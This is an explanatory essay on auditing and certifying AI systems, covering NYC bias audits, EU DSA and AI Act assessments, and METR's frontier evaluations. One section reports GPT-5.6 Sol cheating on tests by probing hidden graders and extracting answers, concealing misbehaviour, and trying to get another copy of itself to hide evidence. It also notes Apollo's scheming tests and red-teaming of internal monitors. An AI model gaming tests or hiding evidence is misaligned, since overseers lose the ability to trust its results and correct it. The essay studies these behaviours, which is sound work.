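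WCAG 3.0 would also let organisations make *assertions* about how they work. A company might assert that it tested its captions with people who need them and fixed the problems they found. It would have to publish who was making the assertion, when the testing took place, and the date of the assertion if that differed from the date of the conformance claim. An assertion describes something the company did, so it can remain true after the site changes, but this also makes it weaker evidence about the current page.

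The editors write that people have often confused conformance to the standard with compliance with the law, and they want to keep the two separate. W3C would define what each tier means, and governments would decide which tier to require of whom. The people who write the test would then no longer decide how much inaccessibility the law should tolerate.

### The accessiBe case

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the software company accessiBe. The company sold accessWidget, an AI-powered plug-in that it said could make any website comply with WCAG. One advertisement in the complaint, quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, promised every business compliance with WCAG and the Americans with Disabilities Act within 48 hours for $490 a year.

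The FTC alleged that accessiBe's plug-in had in some cases failed to make basic parts of websites compliant, including menus, headings, tables, images and recordings. It called the company's claims false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. According to the National Law Review (2025), the company sometimes asked reviewers to remove labels disclosing its sponsorship.

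AccessiBe settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved in April 2025, requires the company to pay $1 million and prohibits misleading claims. According to the National Law Review, accessiBe may not claim without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep one compliant over time.

The second restriction is more relevant to AI audits. An owner who says a page conformed on 10 March needs evidence about that page on that day, but a company that promises continued compliance on any website needs evidence about pages that nobody has written yet. The chatbot's one-year certificate is the same kind of promise, though for only one product. The case concerned a vendor's advertising, so it doesn't establish how the FTC would treat an independent auditor who issued such a certificate after careful testing.

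Fredrikson reports that people have sued scores of companies that used the accessiBe plug-in, alleging that their websites were inaccessible. A shop that bought a chatbot because of its certificate could likewise be the first to hear from a customer whose kitchen has burned.

### Where chatbots differ from web pages

An evaluator can save a web page, and a colleague can examine the same code a month later. If the evaluator found no captions on a video in the saved page, the colleague will also find none. A saved chatbot answer is just as stable, but it is only one of the answers the chatbot might have given. A WCAG evaluator can therefore check whether a page meets a criterion, while a chatbot auditor usually has to estimate how often the chatbot fails and then apply a decision rule.

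Website and chatbot audits also differ in coverage. W3C recommends evaluating an entire product where feasible, and an auditor can check all 40 of the shop's pages. A chatbot audit has to rely on a sample, because nobody can list every question customers might ask. Allowing no failures is strict but possible for a small website, whereas an auditor applying that rule could not honestly pass any chatbot.

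Outsiders can also read a public web page's code, test it with a screen reader and check whether a dated claim still holds, all without the owner's help. This is much harder with a hosted model. A website can show different pages to different visitors, but a missing caption doesn't appear just because someone is auditing the page, whereas a model may respond more cautiously when it is being audited.

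A chatbot is most like a large site that generates its pages on demand, and an auditor can apply W3C's advice about checking the parts almost directly. The shop could have the chatbot answer every refund question by displaying a fixed text that a person has approved. An auditor could then check the text once and would need to sample only whether the chatbot displays it when it should, as with handing safety questions to staff. That would deal with the four invented refund terms better than testing another 1,000 prompts, though an auditor would still need to test the questions that had no approved answer.

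## Laws that require audit figures and laws that require a verdict

Lawmakers who regulate automated systems must also choose whether to require findings or a verdict. New York City makes employers publish figures about their hiring tools but sets no pass mark. The European Union requires an auditor's opinion on whether the largest online platforms comply with the law, and its AI Act will make the providers of some systems declare that those systems meet the Act's requirements.

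| | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | An independent auditor | An independent auditor, chosen and paid by the platform | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| What they must state | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | An opinion: positive, positive with comments or negative | That the system conforms |
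| When | Every year | Every year | Before release, and again after a substantial modification |

### Impact ratios

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or sort job applicants, or employees up for promotion, if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

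For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group who score above the median for the whole sample. The groups are the sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. The *impact ratio* compares each group with the one that did best:

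impact ratio = group's rate / highest rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women. The rates are 50% and 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. US regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

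The ratio can miss what matters to applicants. If half the men and half the women score above the median, both groups have a ratio of 1.0, but the ten highest scores could all belong to men. An employer who interviews only the top ten would meet no women. The ratio also doesn't account for chance. If four of a group's ten applicants advance, and 50% advance in the group with the highest rate, the ratio is 0.8. If only three of the ten had advanced, it would be 0.6.

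### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Readers could therefore see disparities to ask about, though the law attached no consequence to them.

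Missing data made the figures much less informative. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Suppose 50 more people applied for the job above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 84/250, or 33.6%, and their ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the women's rate would be 134/250, or 53.6%. Women would then have the higher rate, so their ratio would be 1.0 and the men's would be 0.50/0.536, or 0.93.

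Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing information probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about these applicants.

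Some audits included no real applicants. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there isn't enough historical data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios reflect that function rather than the tool. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers that used the same vendor's tools, and couldn't always establish why.

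Comparing one year with the next was also hard. Reports often lacked a version number or other details showing whether a tool had changed. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result for anyone who hadn't saved a copy.

A few auditors added verdicts that the law doesn't require. One reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, though employers may have kept failures to themselves. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green for "clear". Readers could see how weak such verdicts were only if the report also disclosed its data and what was missing.

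### Scope and enforcement in New York

Most employers published nothing. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers' websites about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same model, and only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers who comply but can't tell how many of the rest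 are breaking the law.

Employers' discretion also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. An employer whose tool gets a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover the tool, or to keep the audit private and risk a fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. A reader who saw only those reports could mistake the most favorable results for typical ones.

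The city did little to close these gaps. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the reviewers' test calls about hiring tools never reached the city department responsible. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

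Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But most test complaints never reached the department, so it would have little evidence either way. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

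Other states have not copied the New York model. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut will require notices about hiring tools from October 2027 but no bias audits. Courts there may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so a court or agency can reach a verdict even if nobody has audited the tool.

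### Opinions on the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, explain that auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance, describe their tests and justify the size of their samples. The auditors give an opinion on each obligation, and usually an overall opinion. If they find deficiencies, the platform must respond in a separate, public report.

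KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, but gave negative opinions on only 6% of individual obligations. One failed obligation usually seems to be enough for a negative overall opinion, so a reader who sees only that opinion can't tell a platform with one late notice from a platform with dozens of failures.

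The overall opinions don't always follow the same rule either. X, formerly Twitter, received no negative opinion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission, which enforces the law, had so many open investigations into the company. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation, so their auditors gave no overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms, which gives it an interest in how the system looks, but this comparison doesn't make auditors look good.

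### Tests of recommendations and protections for minors

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested four platforms in the first round of audits, published in 2024. Platforms must give users control over the systems that recommend posts and videos. They must also not show advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

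| Platform and auditor | Control over recommendations | Protection of minors |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had stated |
| TikTok, KPMG | Could not determine whether the settings had worked throughout the period | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |

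EY and KPMG applied the same law but answered different questions. Facebook could pass EY's check even if its settings barely changed what users saw. KPMG tried to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked all year, and reached a negative conclusion because it couldn't get enough evidence. A reader who compared only the opinions might think TikTok's settings were worse, when KPMG had just set a harder test.

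Meta had stopped showing ads to users it identified as minors, so its compliance with the rule on advertising to minors depended on how well it identified them. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would still see the ads shown to adults, but under EY's interpretation Meta had no reasonable certainty about that user's age. YouTube's auditor gave no accuracy figure or method in the public report, so readers couldn't tell whether "reasonable accuracy" meant 99% or 80%. The confidential versions may contain more detail, but Solarova and colleagues had no access to them.

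This problem extends beyond recommendations and minors. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit opinions on eight platforms' tools for labelling influencers' paid posts. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they interpreted the duty differently, and some checked it more rigorously than others.

Independent tests have raised doubts about the evidence available to auditors. Solarova and colleagues describe an experiment on the reasons TikTok gave users for recommending a video. TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would have a false account of how the recommender system worked. The feature has since disappeared, so nobody can repeat the test.

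Regulators have also found problems at TikTok. In July, Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) reported a finding about minors' privacy. In November the Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that the recommender system appeared to break the law by drawing users into harmful "rabbit holes". KPMG had found no negative opinions on the recommender rules for any platform in the second round of audits. Both results could be right, because those rules concern explanations and user controls, and a feed with working controls can still harm people who never use them.

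Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users. To check advertising to minors, an auditor would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, and run them for perhaps 20 days. If the younger accounts didn't see significantly fewer personalised ads, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors. But with only a few accounts, the test would often fail a platform that obeyed the law, because it would be too small to show a significant difference. The auditor should first work out how many accounts it would take to detect a difference that matters.

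### Missing benchmarks and withheld opinions

Auditors had the most trouble with the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risks and linked each one to a countermeasure. They rarely judged whether the countermeasures were good enough. There was no settled benchmark for that judgement, so platforms largely set the standard for their own audits.

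Auditors also declined to give opinions on these duties for four platforms that the Commission was investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this because the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. That is a fair reason for caution, but an auditor could still report what it had tested and found. Withholding the opinion is much harder to defend if the report also omits those findings.

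X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, took the opposite approach and gave negative opinions on systemic risk during an open investigation. One of its findings was that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The change replaced a critical opinion with none, although Albert notes that the law doesn't require platforms to keep the same auditor and that other EU rules require rotation.

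The benchmark for protecting minors became clearer in July 2025, when the Commission published guidelines. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that, under these guidelines, self-declared age is no longer enough. A platform could therefore get a positive opinion in 2024 and a negative one in 2026 without changing its age checks. The guidelines aren't binding, so an auditor who uses them as the named standard has to say so.

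The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026, and some were still unpublished at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now measure their protections for minors against the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

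### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for tasks such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The shop's customer-service chatbot belongs to neither group, so its provider wouldn't need to assess it under these rules.

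For most of the listed uses, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For biometric systems, the provider can do this only if it has fully applied recognised standards covering the requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the existing procedure for the product, which may involve a notified body.

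Public statements about the same hiring tool would therefore be very different in New York and the EU. In New York, an outside auditor would calculate the tool's impact ratios without judging them. In the EU, the provider would declare that its own tool conforms to the Act. The provider would also have to tell employers how accurate the tool is, but the Act wouldn't require it to report impact ratios.

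Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to five years for regulated products and four years for the listed uses, and the body can renew it after another assessment. Four years is a long time for software, but the body must also carry out periodic audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The chatbot's invented certificate expires after one year but has no such oversight. A self-assessed system has a declaration with no fixed expiry date instead of a certificate.

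Either kind of system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described in advance don't count. For example, an employer's screening tool could learn from new applications, within limits the provider has documented, without a new assessment. Using it to decide whom to dismiss would be a new purpose.

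The definition works like a validity condition, and is more useful than a rule that would end the verdict whenever a server changed. But the provider may need to test a change to find out whether it affects compliance and so requires a new assessment. A provider that builds its hiring tool on another company's hosted model may not even know that the model has changed. Log-probability tracking or border inputs could prompt it to check, but they can't show whether the tool now treats applicants less fairly.

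Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, argue that outsiders have too little access to check providers' claims. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent. They want researchers and civil society groups to have access to at least the high-risk systems. Without that access, a rejected applicant who doubts a declaration of conformity would have to rely on a regulator to investigate.

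Nobody can yet judge how well these rules work, because EU lawmakers have postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Who used the figures and who acted on the verdicts

New York's figures mainly helped people who were already looking for problems. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios under different assumptions, and the Comptroller's staff could find faults the city had missed. Job seekers gained much less. Wright and colleagues found that the reports were hard to locate and use, and an applicant who found a ratio of 0.84 would still have to decide what it meant and whether to withdraw their application for a job they might need.

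The evidence is mixed on whether the EU's opinions led platforms to correct their faults. According to KPMG, negative opinions fell from 11% of obligations in the first round to 6% in the second. But these percentages leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Replacing a negative opinion with no conclusion, as happened at X, therefore lowers the percentage of negative opinions even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four new services.

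Some platforms made improvements partway through the year, such as adding contact points and supporting more languages. Other faults persisted even where the duty was fairly specific. In the second round, 43% of reports included a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge it. Liberties, a civil liberties group, found no meaningful change on elections and civic debate between the platforms' first and second sets of risk reports.

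A pass mark would not have solved New York's main problems. Employers could still have decided that the law did not cover their tools, and complaints would still have been misrouted. A pass mark might also have given employers with poor results another reason to publish nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, version numbers and a ban on overwriting old audits. These changes would make the figures easier to use, but the city would also have to find out which employers use the tools.

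Publishing more figures would help with some of the EU's problems. If YouTube's auditor had reported how many minors the platform mistook for adults, readers could have decided for themselves whether that was reasonable. But publishing more figures wouldn't have stopped X from changing auditors. The Commission could address that by stating whether auditors may withhold an opinion during an investigation, and by requiring them to publish their findings even if they withhold one.

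Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Services that joined the list in 2024 mostly published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit will probably appear in 2027. Its auditor will have to give an opinion on how OpenAI handles risks to users, including minors. Unless the auditor also publishes the test results, a parent who reads an opinion of "positive with comments" won't know how often ChatGPT gave a child a harmful answer.

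## What outside evaluators of frontier models report, and proposals to certify

An auditor under the Digital Services Act has to give an opinion, but organisations that test *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, usually work by agreement with the developer and can decide how far their conclusions go beyond their results. The 2026 reports from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, contain both findings and verdicts, sometimes in the same paragraph.

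### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but access to the final version matters because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get.

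METR set out to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR gives the model software tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1 and the horizon were 10 hours, the model would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 100-hour tasks.

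GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published its estimate under three rules for scoring such attempts.

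| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the last interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen a plausible number without knowing how much it depended on the scoring rule.

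METR then says it doesn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it reaches the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The table can't support this conclusion, and METR doesn't claim that it does. METR relies instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggest that the model isn't far ahead of the state of the art. The judgement is sensible, and METR words it as a belief. But OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and wrote the threshold, and a trend is a poor guide to the sudden jump in capabilities that such a threshold is meant to detect.

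METR concentrated on what the model could do rather than on its alignment, but it saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI also shared internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. In its summary, METR also called this reassuring about OpenAI, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company could catch clumsy deception and still miss skilled deception. METR partly concedes this, saying that it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection, and that tests before release can't rule out such evasion.

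According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and *in-context scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer or user doesn't share. Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with earlier versions of the same one. Such a comparison can show whether a model deceives more than its predecessor, but not whether either deceives too much. Apollo's work from December 2024 is a good example of stating a finding with its test conditions. It found that several of six models could scheme when "strongly nudged" to pursue a goal, which is little evidence of how often they would scheme without the nudge.

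### Reviews of a developer's own argument

METR also reviews the risk reports that developers write about their own models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it disputed parts of the argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automating research with Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was also very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

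The May verdict concerns whether the evidence demonstrates the claim, like a decision in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. It doesn't mean that the risk is high. An accountant could express the same position as a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer, but AI evaluators have no standard wording for it, so a hurried reader could mistake "not adequately supported" for a warning of danger or dismiss it as a complaint about drafting.

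Outsiders can't repeat these reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that the public hasn't seen, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where this evidence affected its conclusions, so that readers know which parts they must take on trust.

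Anthropic planned to revise both reports, so METR wrote an updated review of each, kept the original review online and added an appendix on the differences. It also promised to publish again if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinion. Anyone can compare two published documents, so this promise is easier to enforce than one about a hosted model.

These reviews take time. METR's *Updates* lists its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under 20 October and 5 November. METR had already published its evaluation of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

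### Access and the right to publish

METR opens its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note about its independence. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the text. Both sides understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still favours such arrangements for now because they let evaluators try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight role.

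Two later arrangements give evaluators more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

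The effect of a redaction depends on what it removes. Readers would lose little if the name of an internal tool were removed, but removing two of the three rows from METR's table would have left only the 11.3-hour figure and made the result look more precise than it was. A dated finding is still true if its publication is delayed, but a verdict may come out after the developer has replaced the model. Evaluators could mark every redaction and give both the date they finished the work and the date of publication.

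Access is a bigger problem for METR than money. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens for using their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can manage without fees. But it produced 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. Developers could still refuse to let METR test their next models before release.

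Deep access also makes an evaluator worth attacking. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. METR's June evaluation is probably near the low end of the scale, since OpenAI supplied the incidents and some of the benchmark scores.

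AAL-2 would be the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company's risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. The levels describe the evidence, not the result, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit, and an advertisement that mentioned only the level would be misleading.

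Brundage and colleagues propose the wider scope to prevent what they call *abstraction errors*, where an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would also examine models that a company uses internally and never sells. In 2026, evaluators from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. Working with a colleague from Redwood Research, they also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies that an audit limited to testing a model's answers would have missed.

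It is harder to identify what the auditor examined when the audit covers a whole company, though. A second evaluator could retest the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI kept it, but nobody can re-examine a company's safety culture as it was in June. A company-wide audit therefore depends more on the auditor's judgement, and more of the report will be verdict.

Several of the paper's authors have a stake in the demand for audits. Some work for METR and Apollo Research, which test models, or for Fathom, which promotes licensed verification. Others work for UL Solutions, a product-testing company, or the AI Underwriting Company. The authors speak for themselves rather than their employers, and not all of them endorse every claim.

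### When a conclusion lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose validity conditions meant to keep verdicts from becoming outdated. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically and reassess after a major release or serious incident. They would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as the API.

METR attached no such conditions to its verdict on OpenAI, but the verdict would suit them well. METR's confidence that OpenAI would notice catastrophic misalignment depended partly on three practices. OpenAI avoided training the model against its written reasoning, which might have taught the model to hide its intentions. It also monitored its internal use of the model extensively and told METR about incidents. An auditor could write that the verdict lapses if OpenAI abandons any of these practices. An auditor could also base a condition on METR's worry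 about models that suddenly misbehave less, though it would be stranger for a verdict to lapse because results improved.

It's much less clear who would notice if a condition failed. Software that monitors the API might detect a new model but not a new training method. If OpenAI stopped reporting incidents, METR couldn't distinguish that from a month in which nothing went wrong. The people best placed to spot a failed condition work for the company that benefits from the verdict. This is a strong argument for resident examiners, who can at least ask the engineers what they changed.

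The trigger also has to cover the right updates. If every update ended the verdict and a new audit took six weeks, a developer that updated its model ten times a year would replace each version before its audit was finished. If only important updates counted, somebody would have to decide which ones were important, and the developers, who know the most about their updates, also have the most to lose from calling one important.

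If a verdict lapses whenever the model changes, people who already rely on it must decide whether to keep using the tool. Suppose a hospital bought a diagnostic tool because of an audit, and the provider then changes the model. The tool may be no worse than before, but nobody now vouches for it. Switching it off could harm patients, while using it as usual would make the lapse pointless. The hospital could settle this in its contract with the provider. For example, the contract could require the provider to report a change within two days, have doctors check every result until an auditor retests the tool, and let the hospital leave after 60 days.

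The hospital also has to find out about the lapse, because a certificate it saved in March will look just as valid in June. Brundage and colleagues want "living assessments, not stale PDFs". A public register showing each verdict's current status would partly meet that aim, if buyers check it or receive alerts.

### Certificates recalculated from measurements

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (CABCA) proposes replacing a certificate's expiry date with continuous checks. Software measures the system while it is in use, compares the measurements with a fixed requirement and recalculates whether the system conforms. The certificate's status can then change from one week to the next without anyone starting a new audit.

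Suppose this software sends the shop's chatbot 1,000 new prompts every week and applies the one-sided 95% rule. A chatbot with a steady 1.2% failure rate will fail that rule 42% of the time, so its certificate would be invalid for about 22 weeks of the year even though the chatbot never changed.

The software could instead pool the last 12 weeks. The same rule allows 214 failures in 12,000 prompts, and this chatbot would average 144, so it would almost never lose the certificate by chance. But if an update raised its failure rate to 4%, each new week would add about 40 failures to the pool and remove about 12, so the total would typically take three weeks to pass 214. At 50,000 conversations a month, about 1,400 would fail while the certificate was still valid. A second rule could limit the damage by suspending the certificate after any single week with at least 30 failures. That would catch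 this update within a week more than nine times in ten, though a smaller deterioration could go unnoticed for much longer.

Continuous certification therefore does more than validity conditions to ensure that failures are noticed, but only failures that software can count. It works well for errors such as wrong closing times, but unsafe product advice is so rare that 1,000 prompts a week would reveal little about it, and an automated grader may miss it even when it occurs.

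The method is least suitable for frontier evaluators' verdicts. A program that recalculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have produced 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on a rule someone had set beforehand. METR could warn readers against all three figures because people had looked at what the model was doing.

### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed in September calls for a verdict on a company's safeguards rather than on its models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do, including in cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, and an independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work. An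 independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

In this respect the audit would resemble a SOC 2 report, and a company could pass it with controls that worked as intended but were too weak. The White House described the job differently in December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor needs to know which job it has accepted before it can write a conclusion.

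The auditor and the internal team must be in place by 31 December 2026. Stan adds that each company must announce a timetable for its technical controls by then. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. So companies may hire auditors a month before there is a standard to audit against. Because the standards are internal, two companies could pass very different tests.

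Government advice may come even later. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the report's three subjects is the control and accountability of models.

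Mascellino reports that President Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) interprets the event the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Supporters of the accord can argue that the companies have promised outside scrutiny without waiting for a law and will meet regularly to agree on standards, and that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

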